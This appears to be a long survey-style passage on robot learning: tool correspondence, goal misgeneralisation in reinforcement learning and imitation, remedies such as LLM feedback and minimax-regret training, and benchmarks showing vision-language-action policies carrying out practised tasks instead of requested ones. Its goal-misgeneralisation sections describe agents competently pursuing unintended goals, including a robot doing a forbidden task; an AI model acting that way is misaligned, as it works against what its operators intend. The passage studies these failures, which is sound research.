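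### Ten changed environments

Gupta and colleagues tested the system on two tasks with a real robot arm. In the first, with 100 demonstrations, the robot swept crumpled paper to one side as recycling and M&M's to the other as organic waste. In the second, with 200 demonstrations, it put a pen or a marker into a mug. The pen and the marker needed different grips and had to enter the mug from different directions.

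Each task had five changed environments. In two of them, the familiar objects lay on a black cloth. The other three had new objects: tortilla chips, a crumpled napkin and drawing pins in the sweeping task, and a pencil, a battery and a wooden block in the mug task. Each method had ten trials in each environment.

| Test | Sweeping: gain over the unaided policy | Mug: gain over the unaided policy |
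|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects and background | 15 points | 25 points |
| Familiar objects on a black cloth | 20 points | 90 points |
| New objects | 76 points | 76 points |

Two other methods also replaced the observation with remembered ones, but chose them without an expert. One chose those with the most similar embeddings from the policy's own vision network, and the other chose those with the most similar DINOv2 features. On the black cloth, the DINOv2 method did about as well as the expert's correspondences in both tasks. With new objects, it succeeded in 37 per cent of sweeping trials and the embedding method in 33 per cent, but neither got any new object into the mug.

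The DINOv2 method swept the napkin correctly because a napkin looks like crumpled paper and belongs in the same pile, but the method failed with the other two objects. With the policy's own embeddings, the robot swept napkins and chips in either direction. Visual similarity therefore predicted function well for the original objects but poorly for most of the new ones.

However, the sweeping task exaggerates the advantage of functional matching. Demonstrations with two kinds of rubbish cannot show a robot that tortilla chips count as organic waste, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that visual features do not determine the type of rubbish. The expert supplied that information, and it would be fairer to give the other methods the same hint, for instance by having DINOv2 search only the M&M's demonstrations when there are chips on the table.

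The mug task is better evidence, because the size and shape that determine how to drop an object are visible. The unaided policy gripped the battery in 90 per cent of trials and the block in 80 per cent, but it never selected a workable way to drop them. With familiar objects, too, the automatic methods succeeded mostly in trials where they had retrieved the same memories as the expert's correspondences, which suggests that the choice of memory matters a great deal.

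People may have a similar weakness. According to the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* entry *Analogy* (2025), early research found that people often fail to recall useful analogous cases they know and tend to recall cases by surface resemblance, though other researchers later disputed this. Gentner suggested in 1983 that close resemblances come to mind easily because either looks or relations can lead to them, while only relations lead to a true analogy. If so, a robot needs as much help finding the right memory as using it.

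In these experiments, the system often asked the expert for help. It averaged 5.2 requests per trial with tortilla chips, 3.4 with the battery, and 3.8 even with crumpled paper, which was a familiar object.

### Correspondence between tools

Other recent work tries to find functional correspondences with less human help. *FUNCTO* (2025) extends matching from visually similar objects within a category to tools that share a function but differ greatly in form. Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MimicFunc*, teach a robot with a single video, including depth, of a person using a tool. Their system reduces the tool to three points: where the hand grips it, where it acts on the target, and its centre. The direction from the centre to the point of action is the *function axis*:

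$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{p_{\text{func}} - p_{\text{center}}}{\lVert p_{\text{func}} - p_{\text{center}} \rVert}$$

The three points also define a plane, which fixes the tool's rotation about that axis. For a new tool, a vision-language model uses the demonstrated points to propose rough regions for the grip and the point of action, and a second network finds the exact places. The robot then plans to align the new tool's point, axis and plane with those in the video at the moment of use. A vision-language model checks a rendering of the planned pose, and if it predicts that the pose would not work, the system tries nearby points and axes.

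Tang and colleagues tested pouring, cutting, scooping, brushing and pounding, with five tools for each and ten trials per tool. With new tools, the robot succeeded in 79.5 per cent of trials, compared with 57.5 per cent for DINOBot, which matches visual features. The demonstration helped locate the point of action. Without it, the vision-language model's estimate was on average 56 pixels from the point volunteers had marked, while the full method's was 18.5 pixels away. Most of the remaining failures came from unstable grips and unexpected collisions rather than from poor correspondence.

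Some success criteria were lenient. For example, a cut counted as successful once the blade touched the target from above. The task description also named the tool, so the robot never had to choose between tools such as a frying pan and a paint roller.

In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026), the robot does have to choose. In one task, it can already pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick, and it has to find a substitute among objects such as canes, crowbars and a selfie stick. A vision-language model first suggests features that might matter, such as the shaft's length or the blade's angle. The system then changes one feature at a time in a 3D model of the hockey stick and tries each version in a simulator. CREST also changed one variable at a time, in a block-stacking task, but here the vision-language model proposes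 the variables. For pulling, the shaft's length and diameter, the blade's length and angle, and the weight all mattered, while the blade's width and thickness hardly did.

The system then adjusts the features that matter on the simulated stick until the stick fits a scan of the candidate object as closely as possible. If the adjusted features fall within the range that worked in the simulator, the system accepts the object and transfers the grip and contact points to it from the reshaped stick.

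Akbulut and colleagues measured the share of suitable tools that each method placed at the top of its list. In the pulling task, their system found 90 per cent of them, DINOv3 (a successor to DINOv2) found 50 per cent, and GPT-5.2, given a picture of the objects, found 20 per cent. In a scooping task, their system found 40 per cent, while DINOv3 and GPT-5.2 found none. In a third task, a four-legged robot had to choose something to stand on to reach a shelf. Their system did no better than an existing network for matching everyday objects to tasks, with both finding 67 per cent.

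The methods that relied on appearance often ranked crowbars too highly. A crowbar has a long shaft and a bent tip, much like a hockey stick, but it was too heavy for the arm. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) states that transfer requires the interaction between the objects to be preserved and the robot to be able to carry out the movement. A crowbar could preserve the interaction with the puck, but this arm could not carry out the movement.

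### When a plausible mapping is wrong

None of these robots infers the roles of objects from its own demonstrations alone. The newer systems also differ in how they would detect a mistake.

| System | Source of the mapping | Check on the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | An expert's phrase | Whether the retrieved actions agree |
| Tang and colleagues | A vision-language model and a matching network, guided by one video | A vision-language model's judgement of the planned pose |
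| Akbulut and colleagues | Features that a vision-language model proposes and a simulator tests | The working range found in simulation, and the tool's weight once the arm lifts it |

Agreement among actions is a weak check because it can detect a vague correspondence but not one that is specific and wrong. If the expert had typed "match pencils with markers", every retrieved memory would show a marker, the actions would agree, and the entropy would be close to zero. The system would then stop asking and treat the pencil as a marker. The check that Tang and colleagues use has a different weakness, since a vision-language model that misjudges a tool's function may also approve a pose based on that misjudgement.

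Testing in a simulator is more independent, because a heavy crowbar fails whatever it looks like. But the test covers only the features that a person or model included, and Akbulut and colleagues estimate that their vision-language model missed about 4 per cent of the features that mattered. The simulator also gave the wrong result in 2 of 24 cases, mainly because it did not model how a toy shoe deforms or how a metal spoon's weight is distributed. Simulation also tests only whether a tool can do the job, so a walking cane may be rated excellent for pulling a puck even though its owner needs it to stand up.

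Gentner anticipated part of this problem. She made her mapping rules depend on structure alone, because analogies that had to seem plausible in advance could not convey anything new. In her account, whether to believe the result is a separate question. Structure mapping therefore transfers a misunderstanding as accurately as an insight. If a robot had learned from Lin and colleagues' demonstrations to put the bottle beside the mug instead of on the coaster, it would find a perfect match in every new kitchen and repeat the mistake.

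Better vision-language models may well supply better mappings, as supporters can argue, and GPT-5.2 was already more useful for suggesting features than for choosing tools. The existing results support a narrower but still valuable claim, that policies often already have a skill that would work on a new kind of object and a correct mapping lets them use it. An incorrect mapping can lead them to use a skill for the wrong goal. If the expert matched tortilla chips with paper, the robot could line up its wiper, sweep the chips cleanly across the table and leave them with the recycling.

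## When a wrong action counts as a wrong goal

A robot arm that sweeps tortilla chips cleanly into the recycling looks like a case of goal misgeneralisation, a term from reinforcement learning whose best-known examples come from video games. It is less clear whether a robot arm can have a wrong goal, because a policy trained by imitation might repeat a practised movement without having any goal.

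### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. A program generates new levels, so memorising one route doesn't help. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

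"Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and raising that share reduced it further. Even when trained without any such levels, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin still had some influence on its behaviour.

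The agent might also have been heading for the wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic's estimates of future reward peaked just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

In Keys and Chests, another game used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key let the agent open more chests. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. The agent behaved as though collecting keys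 were the goal rather than a means of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues call the reward used in training the *intended objective*, $R$, and the reward the agent appears to maximise the *behavioural objective*, $R'$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a changed environment still acts capably but earns little of $R$ because it appears to pursue an $R'$ that differs from $R$.

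To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and the paths it takes are, on average, more probable under an "agent" model than under a "device" model. The agent model assumes that the policy is pursuing one of a list of possible goals $R$, where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each goal. The device model assumes that it is following one of a list of fixed rules $d$, which specify what to do in each position without reference to a goal.

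Langosco and colleagues compared the agent and device explanations in a small grid where any square could be the goal. They used the negative logarithm of the probability, which is lower for a better explanation. For a policy that always went to the square where the goal had been in training, the value was 14.1 for the agent and 30 for the device. Another policy had memorised a single path and got lost when it started elsewhere. Its values were 72 for the agent and 69 for the device, so the device explained it slightly better. The agent explanation has an advantage when one goal explains the moves from many starting points, because a device's rule has to specify each move separately. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments and that it is hard to draw up a useful list of goals.

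*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term for any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task if it can do the task well after a little tuning, such as a better prompt or some extra examples. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new situation, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with another goal instead of the intended one. Langosco and colleagues do not require the model to be capable of the intended task.

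In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it could learn the order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent pursued a wrong goal. It still followed its partner, although it lost points at the wrong spheres and received its score as an input. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure.

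Goal misgeneralisation is a separate problem from a badly specified reward. If the designers of CoinRun had rewarded distance travelled to the right, an agent that ran past the coin would have scored well, and the fault would have been in the reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent scores poorly on the same reward it was trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both faults.

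Whether a robot fails from lack of skill or from pursuing the wrong goal affects what to do next. Improving a policy's skill normally helps with capability failures, but according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), it can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. A robot with a more reliable gripper would drop fewer mugs, but it would also succeed more often at delivering the wrong object.

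### A goal or a habit

Suppose a robot is told to hang up the mug but carries the bowl to the hook. On one view, this can be enough to say that it has the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues state that their definition doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally or to desire it. The definition draws on the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as though it had aims. In this sense, "It takes whatever stands on the left" is a useful description of the robot, because we can use it to predict what the robot will do if someone leaves a knife there.

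The opposing view is that the robot has a habit rather than a goal. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce movements, and these look purposeful because the people who demonstrated them had a purpose. A smooth delivery may therefore be better evidence about the demonstrator than about the policy. It is also easy to attribute a goal to almost anything, as one could by saying that a music box has the goal of playing its tune.

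Both definitions offer some protection against this. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task at which the model does almost as well as possible. Langosco and colleagues' comparison favours a goal only if the goal explains the path better than a fixed rule does. It classified the memorised path, which is a habit in this sense, as a device. The two views therefore differ on fewer cases than it first seems. Both are compatible with the claim that replaying a fixed movement is not pursuing a goal. They also imply different outcomes when the target moves, since a fixed movement would miss it.

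Defenders of the habit view can reply that sight may guide a habit, such as "grip whatever is near this spot". When an object has moved only slightly, such a habit would produce the same behaviour as a goal, so the distinction matters little to people near the robot. Larger changes, such as a blocked route, could still help tell a habit from a goal, because a habit becomes a weaker explanation as the policy finds more ways to reach the same object.

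*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* discusses *internally represented goals*, which include an explicit model of reward and any learned representation that plays a similar role. However, looking inside a network may not reveal which goal it has. In CoinRun, the critic assigned higher value to the wall, but the agent moved through it.

### When there is no reward

*Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022) notes that in standard imitation learning the learner doesn't know the reward. Nothing in training therefore corresponds to the "low reward" in Langosco and colleagues' definition.

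Shah and colleagues' definition needs only some score that training improves, and one of their examples involves no reward. They gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values. When they then gave it $6 + 2$, its output was "What's 6?" The goal "ask at least one question before answering" fitted all ten examples.

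In behavioural cloning, the score is available only for scenes that someone has demonstrated, so we don't have it for the changed scene, where we need it. The natural replacement is the goal test $g$, which checks only the outcome. A benchmark can include such a test, and a person can judge the result on a real table. A policy trained by imitation then misgeneralises its goal if it competently produces a result that fails $g$ but passes another test, $g'$, that the demonstrations also passed.

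The intended goal depends on what people meant, and they may not have had anything definite in mind. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it was then offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

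A bad demonstration is the counterpart of a badly specified reward. If someone labels recordings of bowls being hung up "hang up the mug", a policy that hangs up bowls has learned the behaviour in its training data.

### A test with three conditions

These definitions suggest a practical test for a robot that has acted on the wrong object:

1. The training data fit both the intended goal and the wrong one.
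2. The skill survives the change of scene.
3. When the wrong target moves, the behaviour adjusts to reach it.

The first condition explains how the policy could have learned the wrong goal from correct examples. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states it formally for reinforcement learning. A training situation is *non-distinguishing* if every best way of pursuing the wrong goal is also a best way of pursuing the right one. Any scene with the mug in its usual place on the left is an example.

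The second condition rules out capability failures. Following Shah and colleagues, it should require that the robot can handle the right object as well as the wrong one. If the robot cannot lift a mug from the right-hand side of the table, it may deliver the bowl because it lacks the skill to deliver the mug. A tester can check this by taking the bowl away and asking for the mug again. Scoring the choice of object separately from success also helps. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) does this by recording correct intentions, movements of wrong objects and completed tasks.

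The third condition distinguishes pursuing a goal from repeating a fixed movement. The tester has to move the wrong object further than the gripper's opening, because otherwise the old movement might still catch it. If the wrong goal is a place, such as the corner of a maze, the tester can instead change the starting point or block the usual route and see whether the policy still gets there.

Take the robot that always trained with the mug on the left and the bowl on the right. The tester exchanges the two and says "hang up the mug". Here are three hypothetical outcomes:

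| Outcome | Do the data fit both goals? | Does the skill survive? | Does the arm follow the wrong target? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches for the mug, but the handle slips from the gripper | Yes | No | There is no wrong target | Capability failure |
| The bowl is 15 cm from the mug's old place. The gripper closes on air and travels empty to the hook | Yes | Only the movement does | No | Fixed replay, also a capability failure |
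| The arm carries the bowl to the hook, and does so again after the bowl has moved 15 cm | Yes | Yes, if it can also hang the mug from the right | Yes | Goal misgeneralisation |

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) reports an actual case like that of the empty gripper, in which a policy failed to grasp a bowl but continued along the usual path to the plate. By contrast, in a few trials by Chen and colleagues, the arm followed a wrong object that had moved.

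A single video is not enough to tell the second outcome from the third. If the bowl was exactly where the mug used to be, a fixed replay would have picked it up and delivered it just as smoothly, so the tester has to move the bowl several times. Policies that meet all three conditions may still have gone wrong for different reasons, such as misreading the instruction or misidentifying the object.

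### What robotics researchers call it

Few robotics papers use the term "goal misgeneralisation", but *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) applies it to a robot that competently carries out a task its operator has forbidden. Srivastava and Aqlan record which of ten goal tests the robot passes first and count runs that pass none as stalls. This separates competent behaviour from failure, but it does not show whether the robot would follow a target that moved.

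Others describe similar behaviour in different words:

- *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) refers to "counterfactual failures" and attributes them to "vision shortcuts".
- *LangForce* (2026) also uses "vision shortcut", and calls the apparent obedience that results an "illusion of instruction following".
- *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes an "instruction shortcut", in which a policy attends to the requested object but reaches elsewhere.
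- Chen and colleagues call it "instruction-action binding" when an instruction calls up a familiar movement that doesn't suit the scene.
- *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) simply calls it "incorrect instruction following" when a robot told to move a pink brush approaches a banana.

A "shortcut" is a cue a policy relies on, and "goal misgeneralisation" is a kind of behaviour that can result. One policy can show both, but a policy that finds mugs by their red colour and stops moving when it sees a blue one has used a shortcut without pursuing a wrong goal.

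### Feedback from a language model

The 2 per cent of levels in CoinRun suggest that more varied training is the simplest remedy, but someone has to think of the right variation. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to look for it. Their agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. Two thirds of the way through training, they showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of the agent's routes and asked how the training might fail to generalise. In 80 per cent of queries, it pointed out that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location.

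They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had the language model choose the better route in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a new reward model to predict these choices and used it in place of the original reward for the rest of the training, which took place in the original mazes.

The researchers varied the size of the region where the cheese could lie. With seven of the sizes, the agent trained on the new reward earned more in the test mazes than one trained on the ordinary reward, and with three others it did about as well. It did no better when the cheese had only one possible position. In that case, going to the corner and going to the cheese were the same in every training maze, so the new reward had no mistakes to penalise.

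The language model correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77 per cent of cases. Half of the routes reached it, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The model could solve only 10 per cent of mazes itself, so Nait El Barj and Sautory see its score as a hopeful sign that a model can supervise tasks it cannot do.

### Minimax regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues change what training optimises. When training maximises the average reward and the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, a policy that always goes to the corner can gain very little more reward.

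Their alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a maze $\theta$ and what policy $\pi$ achieves there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

*Minimax regret* training is a way to find the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. An adversary chooses mazes in which the current policy has high regret. If success is worth 1, the corner policy has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere and reachable, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the policy learns to go to the cheese. An adversary that looked only for low rewards might choose mazes with the cheese walled in, where the policy can't learn anything. The regret adversary avoids these mazes because no policy could do better in them, so their regret is zero.

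Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum, its average return on any mixture of the available mazes is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The basic proof assumes that the policy can observe the whole maze and that the adversary is perfect.

Real adversaries are less reliable. In experiments with simplified mazes, the cheese had to be away from the corner in about 10 per cent of mazes before the agent learned to pursue it through ordinary training. With the regret-based methods, 1 per cent was enough, and some needed even less. When the cheese usually lay on a dish instead of in the corner, 1 per cent was also enough for ordinary training.

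In Keys and Chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because it underestimated regret. The practical methods estimate regret by comparing the agent's recent results with its best result so far in the same maze. When chests are scarce, the agent rarely gets a high score by chance, so the estimate understates how much better it could do. When a separate program calculated the best possible score, the same method avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three games at every non-zero proportion of distinguishing mazes tested, down to one in 100,000.

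If there are no distinguishing mazes, the adversary cannot select any unless it can create them by editing others. If it cannot, the agent needs another source of information, such as a mentor it can ask. The method also relies on the reward being correct in the rare mazes, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

Objects in a maze game don't have to be arranged by hand. For a robot arm, a simulator could also swap the mug and the bowl automatically and use the goal test as the reward, and a planner given every object's position could estimate the best possible result. On a real table, a person would have to rearrange the objects, and a policy trained only by imitation would need new demonstrations.

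## Do policies choose the object they are asked for?

Swapping a mug and a bowl in a simulator is useful for testing a finished policy as well as for training one. Several groups have run such tests, mostly on VLAs that succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on familiar tasks. If imitation produces shortcuts, an arm asked for a different object should still carry out the practised task. If broad pretraining has taught these policies what words and objects mean, the arm should at least go to the named object, even if it then drops it.

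### Moving, replacing and removing the object

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes larger changes to LIBERO's scenes than LIBERO's own tests do, one kind at a time. Object changes alter an object's colour, texture or size, position changes move the objects, and task changes replace the requested target or action. The benchmark also includes reworded instructions and new backgrounds. Only the position and task changes are counterfactual.

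Zhou and colleagues tested π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, the predecessor of OpenVLA-OFT, with 50 attempts per task. All three models' success rates fell sharply when positions or tasks changed. In the Goal suite, for example, position changes reduced π0.5 to 38 per cent success and the other two to zero. When they moved the target progressively farther from its usual place, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond about 0.2 units on the simulator's scale, and π0.5 beyond roughly 0.4.

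These scores don't show what the arm did instead, so Zhou and colleagues also watched individual attempts at "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and left its usual spot empty, the gripper went to that spot and closed on air. When they changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm fetched the salad dressing along almost the same path.

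Zhou and colleagues give no counts for these attempts, so we can't tell how common the behaviour is. The policies also had no correct response to draw on from training, since LIBERO's demonstrations show robots completing tasks and never waiting or refusing. Closing the gripper on air is the most informative of the three behaviours. By the three-condition test, it is a fixed replay and not a wrong goal.

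LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark by Fei and colleagues, consists mostly of nuisance changes. It varies the camera, lighting, background, image noise, layout, wording and the arm's starting posture. Modest changes to the camera and the starting posture reduced success the most, from about 95 per cent to below 30, while rewording the instruction had little effect.

In both benchmarks, instructions have surprisingly little influence on what the policies do. An arm still fetches the salad dressing when the instruction is "xxx", which is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' claim that slight rewording disrupts the policies. Elsewhere they report apparent stability under rewording and attribute it to memorisation, which fits the rest of their evidence better.

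Scores on the position and task changes were still low in 2026. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, quote averages of 12.83 per cent for π0.5 and 0 for OpenVLA across the Object, Goal and Spatial suites. In their own system, an AI coding agent writes and revises a program during training, and the program calls existing tools for finding objects, planning grips and moving the arm. The agent developed the program only on ordinary LIBERO scenes, and the finished version completed 45 per cent of 3,000 altered trials. So a robot that first locates the named object and then plans a movement to it can do a good share of the altered tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of locating the object first, because the program also had perception and planning tools that the VLAs lacked.

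### A different request in the same scene

*When Vision Overrides Language* first tests policies on the ordinary LIBERO tasks without the instruction. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | With instructions, average | Without: Spatial | Without: Object | Without: Goal | Without: Long | Without: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
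| π0.5 | 96.9 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

In the Goal suite, whose ten tasks share one scene, a policy that always did the same task would succeed 10 per cent of the time. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 succeeded at almost exactly that rate. Removing the instruction lowered π0's score much more than the others', though its ordinary score is only slightly lower than theirs, so ordinary scores are a poor guide to how much a policy uses language. Part of π0's loss may be a reaction to blank input, which it hadn't met in training.

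The main test is LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that pairs the LIBERO layouts with instructions for other tasks that are feasible in them. Some of its 50 tasks make a background object the target, others involve several steps, and others use objects absent from the policies' LIBERO training. Each task gets 50 attempts. The benchmark records whether the gripper touches the requested object and whether it touches the object from the original training task. The gripper can touch both in one attempt, so the two rates may add up to more than 100 per cent.

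| Policy | Touches the requested object | Touches the training object | Completes the request | Completes the training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

π0.5 touched the training object about twice as often as the requested one, and it completed a task nobody had asked for in three attempts out of five. These arms were not fumbling. They mostly carried out a familiar task well at the wrong time.

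*When Vision Overrides Language* explains the pattern with Bayes' rule. For an action $a$, an observation $o$ and an instruction $l$,

$$P(a \mid o, l) \propto P(a \mid o)\,P(l \mid a, o)$$

The probability a policy gives an action depends on how likely the action is given the scene alone and how well the instruction fits that action. Suppose that after training on one task in a scene, a policy gives the practised action a probability of 0.98 from the scene alone and another action 0.02. An instruction that fits the other action ten times as well changes the odds from 0.98 : 0.02 to 0.98 : 0.20, so the practised action still has a probability of 83 per cent. On this account, the instruction affects the policy's choice, but too little to outweigh the scene.

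If the training object draws policies away from the requested one, they should do better on the requested object when the training object is absent. The researchers removed the training object from the scenes in one of the suites and repeated the same requests. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent, and completion of the request rose from 20 to 40 per cent. Many of the original failures therefore happened even though the policy had the necessary skill. However, the rise does not measure how well the policies follow requests, because even a policy that ignored the words would touch the requested object more often with fewer objects on the table.

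### Amplifying the difference that words make

The same team proposes a correction that needs no new robot data and leaves the original policy unchanged. It computes one movement with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Here $a_{\text{cond}}$ is the action chunk with the instruction, $a_{\text{uncond}}$ is the action chunk without it, and $\omega$ sets the guidance strength. CAG stands for "counterfactual action guidance". At $\omega = 1$ the formula returns the policy's ordinary action.

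Suppose the training object is on the left and the requested one is on the right. Without an instruction the gripper would move 4 cm left, and with it only 1 cm left, so the instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the right. With $\omega = 1.5$, the value used for π0 and π0.5, the movement becomes −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, or half a centimetre to the right. If the instruction had shifted the movement by only 1 mm, the gripper would still move 3.7 cm left even with $\omega = 3$. Larger values of $\omega$ strengthen the instruction's effect but make the movements less accurate.

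The movement without an instruction can come from the same policy with its instruction left blank, or from a second policy trained on images alone. With the blank instruction, π0.5 touched the requested object 40.5 per cent of the time, up from 30.8, and completed the request 16.8 per cent of the time, up from 13.2. Using the second policy raised these figures to 46.3 and 21.7 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT, which hardly responded to words in the first place, still touched the requested object only 11.3 per cent of the time.

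Correcting π0.5 with the second policy made it complete the unrequested training task 24.7 percentage points less often, but the requested task only 8.5 points more often. The team also tried training a single policy with instructions randomly left out, a standard method for this kind of guidance in image generation. This made the results much worse. In the suite with background objects as targets, contact with the requested object fell from 39.3 to 9.5 per cent, presumably because the policy had learned to act without using the instructions.

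A small set of trials on a real robot gave similar results. For each scene, the researchers trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and at most one demonstration of each alternative, then tested each instruction ten times. The robot reached for the correct drink in 29 of 30 attempts when choosing between cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta. In a scene with three identical white cups, the practised task was to pick up the middle one. The robot went to the middle cup in eight of ten attempts when told to take the left cup, and in seven of ten when told to take the right cup. With the correction, these counts were still seven and five. After training on an apple and then a banana, the robot often added the banana when told to put only the apple on the tray.

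The researchers also varied the number of demonstrations for the alternatives. π0.5 never picked up the left cup when it had none. With two, it succeeded in four of ten attempts, and adding the correction raised that to eight. The samples are small, but the results fit the view that narrow data cause much of the problem and that a few demonstrations of a competing request can help a lot.

### Every request from the same starting point

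LIBERO-CF tests a new request against one practised task. In *MANIPSCOPE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ask for each object in turn from an identical starting state. They use RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed robot simulator with 50 training tasks, and add 48 scenes that combine familiar skills with new requests. In one scene, two blocks have the same colour and the robot has to lift the one on a plate. The policies had trained on the ordinary RoboTwin demonstrations, with none for the new scenes.

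Li and colleagues ran twelve released policies 100 times on every scene. The best, G0.5, averaged 40.4 per cent across six types of task. In eleven scenes where the robot had to pick one object from several, 84.6 per cent of the failures involved moving a wrong object by at least 5 cm. Some of these could have been accidental knocks, so the researchers repeated 2,400 attempts and recorded what the gripper did. It had grasped a wrong object in 83 per cent of the failures.

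A success is also ambiguous. A policy that always takes the red block will pass whenever someone asks for red. In ten of the scenes, Li and colleagues therefore saved each starting state and replayed it once for every candidate object, changing only the request. They counted the first candidate to move at least 5 cm as the policy's choice. For a scene with $k$ candidates and $S$ starting states, the score is

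$$P = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\prod_{j=1}^{k} c_{s,j}$$

where $c_{s,j}$ is 1 if the policy chose object $j$ when asked for it from state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if the policy followed every request. With three blocks, a policy that always takes the red one is right a third of the time, but its score is zero. A chooser that ignored the instructions and picked at random each time would get all three right with a probability of 1/27. With two candidates its chance would be 1/4, and over the ten scenes it would average 16 per cent.

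Li and colleagues left two of the twelve policies out of the pooled results, one because it takes task names instead of sentences and the other because it could hardly do the training tasks. The remaining ten followed every request on 3.9 per cent of the 1,000 combinations of policy and starting state. On 68 per cent, they moved the same object first whatever the request. They could therefore do worse than random choice, because always moving the same object first cannot satisfy two different requests.

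To check that the requests made sense, the researchers gave the scenes to a GPT-6 agent, a general-purpose AI model that looks at the camera images and sends movement commands to the arms. It followed every request on 44 of 50 starting states (88 per cent), which rules out the possibility that the scenes were unreadable or the objects out of reach. The agent is not yet a practical replacement for a policy, because it averaged about 12 minutes per attempt across the wider benchmark.

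The preferences were strong and easy to see:

| Request | Runs in which the requested object moved first, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The smaller block | 89 |
| The larger block | 8 |
| The block next to the plate | 99 |
| The block on the plate | 2 |
| The block that is not blue | 72 |
| The block that is not red | 11 |

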